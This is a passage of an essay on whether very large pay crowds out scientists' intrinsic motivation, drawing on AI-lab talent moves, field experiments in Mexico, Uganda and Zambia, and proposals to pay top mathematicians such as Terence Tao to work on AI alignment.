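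Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, after less than a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new models and its assistant, Muse, and that his reasons were unclear. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed it. Ynet's *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* mentions observers who concluded that pay may not have been the deciding factor, since Anthropic is poorer than Meta. That inference is weak, because Anthropic pays high salaries and its stock is rising fast. Waiting for the launch doesn't suggest that Tulloch had stopped caring about the work either, although he may have had financial reasons to wait.

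Three more Thinking Machines founders, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, and Kahn and Goldman suggest that the start-up may have had too little computing power. It is less clear whether Zoph left by choice, because Murati told her staff she had fired him, while OpenAI said he had already told her he might leave.

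Metz soon left OpenAI and joined Meta in August, according to Fried (2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, said she was leaving Thinking Machines because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. A report days later said she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

Google lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start a company. For *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) spoke to five current and former employees of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, low morale and the attraction of stock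 in companies about to go public. DeepMind had also begun to delay some papers by six months and moved people from open-ended science to products. One former engineer said that people who thought they were joining a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

That complaint comes closer to crowding out than anything else in these accounts. Frey's theory covers rules as well as payments, and researchers who can no longer choose their projects or publish freely may well feel controlled. But the cause would be the new restrictions, not the money. Stern's biologists, who accepted lower pay in exchange for scientific freedom, would probably have disliked such restrictions too.

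The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, reportedly two months before some of his stock was due to vest, and warned that AI companies were compromising on oversight to keep up with competitors. His supporters saw his giving up the stock as proof of his sincerity, while others suspected personal motives. If his supporters are right, high pay had not weakened his convictions, though we can't tell how common that is.

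### What the retention figures measure

Burleigh cites retention figures to support Amodei's claim that Anthropic's culture was stronger than Meta's money. The first column of figures in the table comes from SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, and the second from Zeki Data, a British company whose analysis Nolan describes. Zeki used public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

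| Company | Employees still there two years after being hired | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire published its figures on 20 May 2025, before Meta's hiring spree, so they can't show how anyone responded to Meta's offers. They cover people who started between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. They might help to explain why Meta felt it had to make the offers.

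Zeki's figures are recent enough, but a fast-growing company will have many arrivals for each departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate. We can roughly correct for this. With 22 arrivals per departure, Anthropic grows by 21 people for each one who leaves. Its research and engineering staff has grown by an average of 152 percent a year since 2022, which implies about 7 departures a year for every 100 people at the start of the year. The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97 percent a year, gives about 21. So Anthropic seems to have kept a larger share of its staff, though the calculation assumes that 2025 was an average year for growth.

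The figures don't show why people stayed. The mission, the rising stock and the chance to work at a leading lab would all encourage them to stay. Meta also continued to attract people. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

### Did anyone lose interest?

In Deci's experiment, a student who had lost interest in the puzzle could pick up a magazine. Most of the AI researchers who left, by contrast, went on to similar work for a competitor or for themselves. People often change employers because of a reorganization, a better project, a colleague's higher pay or more valuable stock, and they can do so without losing interest in AI. However, reporters are much more likely to notice a famous scientist who changes companies than one who stays but loses interest.

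The acceptances also do not show that the money did no harm, because the price effect could hide a loss of interest. To find out, economists would need a full list of the offers, including refused ones, and a measure of each person's interest before the offer. They could then compare recruits with equally able colleagues whom Meta never approached. If Meta's choices were as arbitrary as Amodei's dart, the comparison would be almost as good as a randomized experiment.

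The best comparison would be between highly paid recruits and lower-paid colleagues on the same team. A bad reorganization should affect both groups, whereas resentment over unequal pay should mostly affect those who earned less. If only the highly paid recruits became less interested, that would suggest crowding out. It would also help to follow the recruits after their last payment and ask what they work on when nobody requires it. Even then, a recruit who stops may be rich enough to do something else, like some of the Fields medallists.

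### Does such pay harm science?

High pay could harm science even if researchers stayed as curious as ever. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, published in *Nature*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that high pay draws people out of universities, where they can follow their curiosity and criticize companies independently. They cite an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

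Sanders and Schneier also think the companies overrate individual genius. Larger teams tend to write more influential papers, and discoveries such as that of gravitational waves took large collaborations. They would rather see money spent on strong institutions. They want universities to raise the pay of graduate students and postdocs, limit raises for star professors and compete by offering intellectual freedom. In support, they cite evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20 percent less pay if they allow them to publish.

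The evidence that universities are losing researchers is weaker than it looks. The estimate compares two groups that differ in both age and citations, and the paper came out in 2025, so it can hardly have measured the response to Meta's offers. The point about teams doesn't show that star researchers are overpaid. Meta was hiring people to work in teams, and someone who chooses the right direction for a hundred colleagues may be worth far more than someone who works alone.

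The best reply to Sanders and Schneier is that these salaries are small compared with what the companies spend on computing. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* makes this argument, and Altman has said something similar. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1 percent less, she saves the company $100 million a year. That is more than the yearly cost of the $250 million, four-year package that Sanders and Schneier give as an example.

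This reply explains why a company might sensibly pay so much, but a university that loses its best young researchers is no better off. The reply also depends on few other people being able to have the same idea, which Altman doubts. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports his guess that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could do this kind of work, while some companies chase "a few shiny names". He was losing staff to Meta when he said this, but if he is right, a company might do better to search more widely than to bid more for the same people.

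## Does high pay attract less committed people or make the work look mercenary?

Altman's contrast between missionaries and mercenaries depends on the belief that enormous pay mostly attracts people who care less about the work. Economists have tested similar beliefs by advertising the same job differently in different places and comparing the people who applied. The jobs were in public service in poor areas, not in research, but the economists measured applicants' motives before anyone started work, which we can't do for Meta's recruits.

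A large fee could also make a researcher look mercenary to her colleagues, whatever her real motives. The evidence on this effect comes from other experiments, in which people did good deeds in public or judged others who profited from doing them.

### Higher wages in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 people to report on which public services were lacking in 167 of its poorest municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment drive, which covered 106 localities. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 randomly chosen localities and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that included an intelligence test, a personality test and a standard questionnaire about their motivation for public service.

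Applicants in the high-wage localities had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs, scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and were more conscientious. They also scored slightly higher on public service motivation, by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas people who worry about high pay would expect them to score lower.

The applicants' reported behaviour was less encouraging. About 61 percent of those in the low-wage localities said they had done charity work in the past year, and the figure was about 10 points lower where the wage was higher. Volunteering did not clearly differ. Some applicants may have exaggerated their compassion, since they wanted a government job when they filled in the questionnaire. Raising the wage by a third seems to have done no clear harm to applicants' motivation.

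The higher wage also made it easier to fill the posts. The government made offers to randomly chosen applicants who had reached a minimum score on the intelligence test, and 58 percent accepted at the higher wage and 43 percent at the lower one. However, J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by a research network that specializes in randomized trials, points out that nobody checked whether the more impressive applicants did better work.

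Dal Bó and his co-authors use a simple model to explain how a higher wage could attract more dedicated people. A person applies if the wage, plus the value she places on public service, is at least as much as she could earn elsewhere. If she could earn 4,800 pesos a month elsewhere, she applies at a wage of 3,750 only if public service is worth at least 1,050 pesos a month to her, but at 5,000 she applies even if it is worth nothing to her. So among people who could earn the same elsewhere, a higher wage lowers the average dedication of those who apply. It can raise the average across all applicants only if people who could earn more elsewhere also tend to be more dedicated, which seems to have been true in Mexico.

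### Advertised earnings in Uganda

In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) found that the promise of more money put dedicated people off. She worked with BRAC, a large charity that recruits women in Ugandan villages as part-time health promoters. They visit households, teach people about health and check on pregnant women and new mothers, but also sell soap, medicines and other goods for a small profit.

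Promoters' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could quote different figures for the same job. One leaflet mentioned earnings of at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), another up to 30,000 ($9) and a third up to 200,000 ($59). J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes two experiments with these leaflets, which Deserranno assigned at random.

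In the first, 6,845 women read a leaflet, and half of them answered questions about what the job was like. In the comparison group, 40 percent thought that private goals such as earning money came before goals such as improving health. The share was 7 percentage points higher among women who had read the 200,000-shilling leaflet.

In the second experiment, 4,863 other women could apply for the job. Higher advertised earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants, according to *Financial Incentives as Signals*. But women who had previously volunteered in health care, who were among those BRAC most wanted, were less likely to apply when advertised earnings were higher. Women who had never volunteered in health care were more likely to apply.

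The women recruited with the highest figure also did worse in the job. They carried out fewer checks on mothers, and after two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the lowest figure. J-PAL describes this as a 72 percent higher dropout rate, which implies that about a third of them left, compared with about a fifth of the lowest-figure group.

Deserranno attributes these differences to motivation, because more socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better. But some women may have left because they earned less than they expected. A woman who had read about earnings of 200,000 shillings and then earned 20,000 had good reason to leave, however much she cared about health. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes the women who left more often as promoters who had received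 "a negative surprise on earnings". Disappointment can't explain who applied, though, because the women applied before they had earned anything.

### Career prospects in Zambia

Ashraf and her colleagues ran an experiment in 2010, when the Zambian government was creating a new post for community health workers in remote areas. They varied the career prospects advertised on recruitment posters and left pay out. In half of the 48 districts, the posters read "Want to serve your community?" In the other half, they advertised the chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed better jobs that could follow, such as nurse and clinical officer.

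The career posters attracted applicants with better school exam results. To measure how much applicants cared about their community, the researchers asked whether they expected to stay there and how closely they identified its interests with their own. The average score was 2.34 with the career poster and 2.51 with the service poster. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, although Ashraf and colleagues write that career prospects attracted less public-spirited applicants.

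The people hired were equally public-spirited in both groups, with an average score of 2.55. Local panels had interviewed nearly five candidates for each post and strongly favoured those with the best exam results. The most able candidates tended to be highly committed whichever poster they had seen. Any shortage of commitment was among weaker candidates, whom the panels mostly turned down.

Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that someone with excellent exam results can usually earn more elsewhere, so she will apply for a modestly paid village job only if she cares about it. A less able applicant may apply without caring about the job because she has no better offer.

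All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in their work should mainly reflect who they were. Over 18 months, those recruited with the career poster made 29 percent more household visits. In the areas they served, 30 percent more women gave birth at a health centre. About 16 percent of young children there were underweight, compared with 21 percent elsewhere, though that estimate is imprecise.

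Recruits who answered the service poster don't seem to have lost enthusiasm when they discovered that they had joined a career ladder. Only 4 percent of them dropped out during training, and they were as likely as the career recruits to stay in the job afterwards. A loss of enthusiasm would have been a form of crowding out, and would have made the career recruits look better by comparison.

### Why did the three experiments disagree?

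| Country | What varied | Who applied | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Monthly wage of about $375 or $500 | More able people, with at least as much stated motivation | More people accepted the higher wage; nobody measured their work |
| Uganda | Advertised earnings of about $2 to $59 a month | More people, but fewer experienced health volunteers | Recruits who saw the highest figure quit more often and did fewer checks |
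| Zambia | Emphasis on service or on a career | People with better exam results, possibly less public-spirited | Career recruits were equally public-spirited and made more visits |

The most likely reason is that the pay changed what applicants thought the job involved. A Ugandan health promoter's work includes selling, so applicants could reasonably guess that one earning 200,000 shillings a month spent most of her time on it. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model, a high bonus signals that a task is unpleasant, but here high pay signaled that the job did less good, which would mainly bother people who wanted to do good.

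The Mexican job was an ordinary salaried post, and the higher wage gave applicants little reason to think its purpose was different. In Zambia, the researchers asked new recruits to divide 50 beans among the benefits they expected from the job. Recruits who had seen the career poster put more beans on a good career than the other recruits did, but both groups expected similar pay and put the most beans on serving the community.

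The size of the difference may also have mattered. The highest figure in Uganda was nearly 29 times the lowest, while the Mexican wages differed by a third. The employers also selected applicants differently. In Uganda, a single BRAC officer picked one woman from an average of two or three applicants, so losing one committed volunteer could easily change who got the job. Zambian panels had more applicants to choose from.

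Ashraf and colleagues list three conditions for a result like theirs: everyone must know that the job benefits others, recruiters must be able to recognize ability, and able people must have more to gain from their ability elsewhere. If the job paid able people as well as any other, they would apply whether or not they cared about it.

That third condition makes it hard to apply the Zambian result to very high pay. A mathematician who gives up a lucrative job for a modest fellowship shows that she cares about the research problem, but accepting $5 million to work on it wouldn't show that.

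It is also unclear how far better recruitment can improve public services in general. In a later experiment in Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that financial incentives and community monitoring helped, with limited crowding out, but they reported "no good news" on recruitment (*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*).

### How payment blurs a motive

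Suppose the foundation picks the right person and she accepts. Her colleagues wonder why she is working on the problem. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole modelled what onlookers infer when someone does something worthwhile for pay.

In the model, people differ in how much they value the work for its own sake, *v*, and in how much they value a dollar, *m*. If the mathematician earns *y* dollars an hour, each hour is worth *v* + *my* to her, plus the value of any good opinion it brings her. She keeps working until the burden of another hour outweighs what it is worth to her. Her colleagues know her hours and her fee, so they can work out the total, *v* + *my*, but they can't see how much of it is *v*.

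If she is unpaid, *y* is zero and the total is simply her interest in the work. Once she is paid, long hours could mean that she is fascinated or that she is fond of money. Her colleagues' best guess depends on how much people vary in each respect. If the two motives are unrelated and follow bell curves, the share of her unusual effort that they should credit to interest is

ρ = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + *y*²σₘ²)

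where σᵥ is the standard deviation of *v* across people and σₘ is the standard deviation of *m*. The fee appears only in the denominator, so a higher fee always means less credit.

Suppose the value people put on an hour of the work has a standard deviation of $20, and the value they put on a dollar averages $1, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. The mathematician's colleagues conclude from her hours that an hour's work is worth $40 more to her than to the average person on the same fee. If she is unpaid, they attribute all $40 to interest. If she earns $40 an hour, ρ is 400/(400 + 400), or one half, so they attribute $20 to interest. At $120 an hour, ρ is 400/(400 + 3,600), or one tenth, so they attribute only $4 to interest. At that fee, they can't learn much about her interest from her hours, but they have no evidence that she doesn't care.

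This can change how much she works. Suppose she values the good opinion she earns from another unpaid hour at $100. Payment reduces that value to $100 × ρ.

| Fee per hour | Share credited to interest | Value of good opinion | Fee plus good opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $100 | $100 |
| $10 | 94% | $94 | $104 |
| $40 | 50% | $50 | $90 |
| $120 | 10% | $10 | $130 |

With these numbers, she would work less for any fee between $20 and $80 an hour than for nothing, even though her interest in the problem never changes. Above $80, the price effect outweighs the lost credit, and she works more than she would for nothing while getting very little credit for caring. Bénabou and Tirole also allow for people who dislike looking greedy, which would widen the range in which payment backfires.

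The result depends on how much she cares about her reputation and what her colleagues already know about her. If the good opinion from an unpaid hour were worth $50 to her instead of $100, she would not work less at any fee. Colleagues who watched her give up her weekends for months already know she works without a fee, so the money should affect their opinion less than a stranger's.

### Working in public and in private

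If payment backfires because it spoils a person's image, it should work better when nobody is watching. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). They asked students to press two keys alternately for five minutes, and donated money to a charity according to how many times they did so. The charity was either the American Red Cross, which most students admired, or the National Rifle Association, which most did not. Half of the students also earned money for themselves. Half worked in private, while the rest had to tell the other participants afterwards what they had done and whether they had been paid.

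Students who worked for the Red Cross without pay pressed the keys much more when they had to report their results, so they cared how they looked. Paying students increased their effort in private but did not clearly increase it in public. The 2006 model predicts this if the money gave them a reason to work but reduced the credit they got for it.

Another possible explanation is that students in the public group had little room to go faster, since they were already pressing quickly without pay. The groups were also small, with about 160 students split across eight. But a follow-up with people on exercise bikes at a university gym showed a similar pattern, which makes the result more believable.

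Neither test shows that anyone's interest fell, and pressing two keys is not an interesting task to begin with. The students were also trying to look generous, whereas a scientist may care more about looking clever or independent. The results do suggest that publicity can make a payment less effective. A funder could keep individual fees secret, but if colleagues know that it pays some people millions, they may suspect everyone it employs of working for the money.

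### How people judge mixed motives

Bénabou and Tirole assume that onlookers reason correctly from what they see, but real onlookers can be much harsher. In *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain asked people to judge a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. People judged the man less moral when he volunteered at the shelter, although his motive was equally selfish in both cases and only his work at the shelter helped the homeless.

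Newman and Cain think people compare someone who gains from a good deed with a person who would have done it for nothing. They don't make that comparison for a man helping out in a coffee shop, because nobody expects that to be charitable. People judged a man who gained from a good deed less harshly when they were told he could have chosen the coffee shop instead. So a funder might soften criticism of a large fee by pointing out that the researcher would otherwise be earning the same money at, for example, a hedge fund.

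Employers make a related mistake, according to Rellie Derfler-Rozin and Marko Pitesa's *Motivation Purity Bias* (2020). In their studies, people making hiring decisions, including experienced managers, were less willing to choose candidates who showed an interest in pay or benefits. They assumed that these candidates cared less about the work itself. Yet among the industrial scientists Sauermann and Cohen studied, how much someone valued salary was almost unrelated to how much they valued intellectual challenge.

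The bias against candidates who ask about pay changes who gets hired, unlike the effects on a person's reputation. A mathematician with children and a mortgage may have to ask about the salary, while a richer colleague can talk only about the research. Candidates can also learn to keep quiet about money, and employers can then infer very little about their motives from their silence.

In both papers, people judge strangers, often from a short description. Scientists usually know much more about their colleagues, including what they have published and which jobs they have turned down. The harsh judgements are therefore more likely to come from journalists, the public, or researchers judging a newcomer to their field.

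### The effective altruists' dispute over salaries

Effective altruists, who try to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, have argued about these questions for years. As the movement's organizations grew richer, some raised their salaries. One advertised for an office manager in New York at $85,000 to $100,000, when such jobs in the city typically paid about $55,000. A critic thought this was too generous. A defender replied that Google paid its office managers $85,000 and that this job was probably harder than most.

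Critics mainly fear that high salaries will lead organizations to hire more people for whom helping others is a secondary concern. A less committed researcher might choose the questions she finds most stimulating over the most useful ones, and a less committed manager might hire more people like himself. Interviewers would struggle to spot small differences in commitment, so the movement could gradually change without anyone intending it.

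Some also worry that high pay puts off the most committed people. A person who wants to make as much difference as possible may see a large salary and assume that someone good will take the job anyway and that she would do more good elsewhere. As in Uganda, the salary changes what an altruist believes about the job. But she could just as well conclude that the salary is high because the post is hard to fill, or because a well-informed funder thinks the work is valuable. Nobody seems to have tested which conclusion people draw.

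Defenders of high pay reply that accepting a low salary is a poor test of commitment. Many people would accept a modest salary from a charity without sharing effective altruism's unusual priorities, and some who do share them have families to support or very well-paid alternatives. Defenders also cite a survey of the general public in which willingness to make sacrifices for others correlated only weakly (about 0.24) with a preference for the most effective ways of helping. Another member of the movement objected that the researchers had chosen their questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have made the correlation too high or too low. A different measure of concern for others gave a correlation of 0.39, which is still too weak for an employer to infer one quality from the other with confidence.

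Defenders of high pay also reply that low pay excludes able people. Software engineers and consultants who join these organizations often take a pay cut already, and some early staff gave up more than 70 percent of what they could have earned. Defenders add that an overpaid altruist can give the extra money away, but an organization never meets the people who don't apply because the pay is too low.

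The experiments support the second reply better than the critics' fear, at least for ordinary increases. In Mexico, a higher wage attracted abler applicants and made them more likely to accept, with no clear loss of motivation. In Zambia, career prospects may have attracted some less committed people, but the panels rarely hired them. The Ugandan experiment supports the critics, though partly because the advertised earnings made a charitable job look commercial. BRAC responded by emphasizing volunteering more and money less in its recruitment. An organization whose purpose is obvious should have less of this problem.

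The critics' case is stronger when salaries approach or exceed what people could earn elsewhere, because Ashraf and colleagues' third condition then fails and taking the job no longer requires a sacrifice. One critic worried mainly about salaries above $150,000, or more than 120 percent of the market rate. He suggested paying at most 80 percent of the market rate, with a bigger discount for better-paid people, so that someone who could earn $200,000 would get $120,000. This would test commitment better than a low salary for everyone, because $120,000 is a sacrifice for a successful engineer and a large raise for many new graduates. It still wouldn't show whether someone is devoted to this cause or just willing to earn less in general, and it would put off some able, committed people.

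Effective altruists also disagree about how high salaries affect a charity's image. Some think they make the charity look self-serving. One member who works on AI safety argued that high salaries attract ambitious people by making the work look important, and that these people's motives don't matter as long as the organization can measure their results. Another replied that people who come for the money may steer an organization towards whatever pays best.

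Much of this depends on how easily an employer can check the work. The Zambian health workers reported each visit by text message, and the researchers could ask households whether anyone had come. If a scientist picks an interesting question over a useful one, her employer may not find out for years. The employer would then have reason to look for evidence of commitment before hiring her, and months of unpaid weekend work would be better evidence than her willingness to accept a low salary.

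## Would large cash offers draw top scientists to AI alignment or put them off?

Months of unpaid work are good evidence that someone cares about a problem, but most of the people Greg Colbourn wanted to recruit had never worked on AI alignment. They included champion programmers and mathematicians like Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Colbourn suggested asking leading alignment researchers whom they would choose for a "dream team", then inviting those they named who were otherwise unlikely to work on the problem.

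### A fellowship nobody could apply for

The usual fee would be $5 million for a year, though Colbourn would have considered contracts as short as three months and sums as high as $1 billion. Fellows would not have to solve or publish anything. They would discuss their progress privately with the funder, work from home if they liked, and return to their old jobs afterwards. The funder might also compensate their employers. Colbourn imagined $10 million for Tao and $5 million for UCLA, for example.

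He expected people to object that great mathematicians don't care about money. He answered that few of them have ever had to turn down a very large sum for honest work, and that someone who doesn't want a bigger house may still want to fund scholarships or found an institute. Giving the money away could also reduce the image effect, since a mathematician who spends her fee on other people's research looks less greedy than one who keeps it. Among the Swedish women invited to give blood, the option of passing the payment to charity seemed to undo the harm done by offering it.

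The fellowship might begin with a two-week retreat, to which scientists could bring their families. They would spend one week reading and the other talking to alignment researchers, and those who showed real interest would then get the longer offer. A retreat is a sensible way to let interest develop before much money changes hands. But if the guests know that showing interest could earn them $5 million, they have a strong incentive to feign it. The funder would learn more about their interest by paying for the retreat without mentioning the possible later offer.

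### Why nobody tried it

Colbourn himself listed many ways the plan could backfire. Brilliant people who didn't care about the problem might take the money because nobody expected results. Fellows who did care might get used to being rich and leave for work that made AI more powerful. The publicity might bring more investment into AI companies. Fellows might write impressive but irrelevant papers that everyone else felt obliged to read, or publish something that helped people build dangerous systems. A clumsy approach could make scientists think less of the whole field. To reduce some of these risks, he would have asked candidates for a rough research plan before the fellowship began.

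The worry that fellows would get used to being rich comes closest to crowding out, because the payment would change what they wanted. But a fellow who leaves for a better-paid job may still find alignment as interesting as before.

Colbourn spent about a year discussing the idea and looking for an organization to run it, but none was keen enough to try even the retreat. He later guessed that funders were wary of doing harm, and that the idea seemed too strange before ChatGPT. He was about to publish it in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX had been a major funder of effective altruism, so it seemed a bad time to propose spending millions on mathematicians.

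When he published the plan in March 2023, he already thought a worldwide halt to developing human-level AI was more urgent. He was even more sceptical of the plan in a later comment, because he thought there was less time left and that making superintelligent AI safe might be impossible. He called the fellowship the best idea of 2022 and a pause the best idea of 2024. He lost confidence in the plan because his views about AI changed. Nobody had made mathematicians the offer, so he had no new evidence about how they react to money.

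### Why critics expected it to fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, doubted that the money would work. In a comment quoted by P., a user of the forum LessWrong, he said his organization would certainly pay Tao if Tao wanted to work on the problem. But every adviser he had asked said that people like Tao can't be paid to work on things that don't interest them. He added that his side had already checked this extensively with university professors.

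This evidence is second-hand, and in the passage P. quotes, Yudkowsky doesn't say how many professors they approached or how much they offered. One reader replied that mathematicians had joined hedge funds and Huawei, though pay was probably not the only attraction.

The advisers were saying that the price effect is close to zero for scientists who find alignment dull, or that money gets them to spend time on the problem but not to do their best thinking. Even if the advisers were right, this isn't crowding out, because these scientists have no intrinsic interest to lose.

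Colbourn quotes another objection from Yudkowsky, that famous geniuses usually made their names in fields where people can quickly tell whether a result is right. They may have chosen those fields for that reason, and they may do worse where nobody can tell. He thought they wouldn't know where the real difficulties in alignment lay and couldn't tell good work from bad. He thought the funders couldn't tell either, unless he judged everything himself, which he didn't have the stamina to do.

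Colbourn replied that this might be true but that someone should at least test it. He also thought it silly to supervise people who are cleverer than their supervisors. But clever people can still pick the wrong question. And if funders can't recognize good alignment research, they couldn't tell whether a trial of the fellowship had succeeded. They could still learn who accepted, who stayed and who kept working on the problem afterwards, which would at least answer the questions about motivation.

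Colbourn's worry about attracting people who only want the money concerns selection. His plan partly guards against this because the funder decides whom to invite. A public advertisement for $5 million a year would attract many people with doctorates who exaggerate their expertise. With invitations, the risk is only that the least interested people on the list accept along with the rest.

One reader of Colbourn's post raised the possibility that large offers could crowd out scientists' intrinsic interest, but added that newer studies dispute this effect and that bringing a good team together probably matters more.

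| Objection | What would go wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Top people can't be paid to care | They refuse, or accept and give it half their attention | A question that suits them |
| Funders can't judge the work | Fellows work hard on the wrong things | Better judges and clearer problems |
| The money attracts the wrong people | Uninterested people accept | Lower pay, or proof of earlier interest |
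| Crowding out | Interested people become less interested | Fixed pay and freedom to change direction |

Any of the problems in the first three rows could make the fellowship fail, even if payment reduced nobody's interest. A fellow might love the subject all year and prove beautiful theorems that have no bearing on real AI systems. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Lower pay would keep out people who only want money, but more of the others would turn the offer down. More freedom should protect a fellow's interest, but the funder would find it harder to tell whether her work is useful.

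### The letter to Terence Tao

People in these discussions use Tao's name partly as shorthand for any mathematician of his ability. In 2022 P. decided that somebody should ask him, and posted a draft email to him on LessWrong with a deadline for objections. In the draft, P. wrote that alignment was extremely important and urgent, and that the leaders of two AI research organizations, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, wanted him. Hassabis had talked on a podcast about assembling a team of great scientists when very powerful AI was close.

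Most readers who commented on the draft's wording disliked it. The most detailed critic found it pushy. He thought it ignored Tao's curiosity and gave Tao no reason to trust a stranger's judgement of what was urgent. Another pointed out that cranks constantly tell Tao how to spend his time. Several wanted the approach to come from a colleague or another respected person, and one feared that a stream of clumsy emails would exhaust Tao's patience.

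These critics were worried about control, much as Deci was, although the email didn't specify a sum. Telling a mathematician what she ought to care about can put her off, whether or not she is also offered money. If a funder offers her millions in the same tone and she declines, the funder might wrongly blame the money.

P. later reported that someone with a better chance of success would contact Tao soon, and turned to other people. A reader later asked for news but found no reported result. Even if Tao had refused, he would have been refusing a vague suggestion, which would have told us very little about how he would answer an offer of $5 million or $10 million.

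### How Scott Aaronson came to work on alignment

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing, did accept an offer. In February 2022, readers commenting on his blog post *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English* asked what it would take for him to work on alignment. He answered that he would mainly need a technical question about alignment, even a small one, that interested him and that he might be able to answer. He said he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should.

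A reader named Matt Putz then asked Aaronson whether any amount of money would persuade him. Aaronson wrote that for him "it's not about money", but he thought $500,000 could be enough to justify a year's leave to his family if some team had interesting problems he could contribute to. He added that the team could probably spend the money better on other people, perhaps even his students.

One of P.'s readers soon proposed that effective altruists pay him the $500,000. This treated the money as sufficient, but P. had also asked for an interesting problem. The money would have made the year acceptable to his household without making him want to do the work. He also doesn't seem to have found the question insulting, which is mild evidence against the idea that merely mentioning a large sum offends serious researchers.

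Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious. In June, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he would take a year's leave to work at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety. He would do most of the work from home in Texas, keep 30 percent of his time for his quantum research centre and students, and return to full-time teaching afterwards. He was still considering several projects. He didn't say what OpenAI would pay him, so we don't know whether it was close to $500,000.

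He gave several reasons for changing his mind. Recent systems such as GPT-3 had made worrying about advanced AI seem prudent to him, and researchers could test their ideas on them. His former student Paul Christiano, who had left quantum computing for alignment, had helped lay the foundations of a mathematical theory. Long conversations with Leike and others convinced him that OpenAI's researchers took the subject seriously. He was also looking forward to a break from teaching.

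Aaronson also admitted that he had kept his distance from the subject until he could point to dramatic progress in AI to justify it to critics. This is an image effect, but it came from the field's reputation, not pay. If other scientists feel the same way, a funder may gain more from making alignment respectable than from raising its offer. One of Colbourn's readers similarly complained that AI safety was more of a social scene than a research community and that many capable people wouldn't fit in.

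Colbourn found Aaronson's case encouraging because it seemed to him that a serious offer had been enough. But Aaronson had just said publicly what would interest him when Leike wrote to him, and several months of persuasion followed. OpenAI's offer also involved a much smaller change than most of Colbourn's fellows would face. Aaronson had started his doctorate in AI, and he planned to keep doing the same kind of mathematics, applied to new questions.

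Aaronson seems to have stayed interested afterwards. He was still at OpenAI when Filan (2023) interviewed him the following April, and his one-year leave eventually became two. In *Openness on OpenAI*, published in May 2024, he wrote that he would turn part of his academic work towards AI safety, recruit students for it and apply for grants. He now thought that avoiding the subject for 15 years had been a huge mistake. He was a temporary contractor and owned no OpenAI stock, so he had no shareholder's interest in praising the company.

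He intended to continue the research after the payments stopped, which is the kind of persistence Deci measured with puzzles. But he wrote this while OpenAI was still paying him, and people don't always carry out such intentions. He also said he never wanted a job in which he had to speak for an organization or censor himself about his main research problems, so he might have reacted badly to a more controlling contract.

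One case is enough to show that an eminent scientist can take a paid post in alignment and leave it more committed than when he started. But it doesn't show how often that happens or what the pay contributed. For that, we would need to know about the people who turned down similar offers, most of whom have had no reason to write publicly about it.

### Why refuse $5 million?

Aaronson could use his existing methods in alignment research, but a geometer may have to leave most of hers behind. Myers found that it takes substantial funding to get biomedical scientists to change topic even slightly, and moving from geometry to alignment is a much bigger change.

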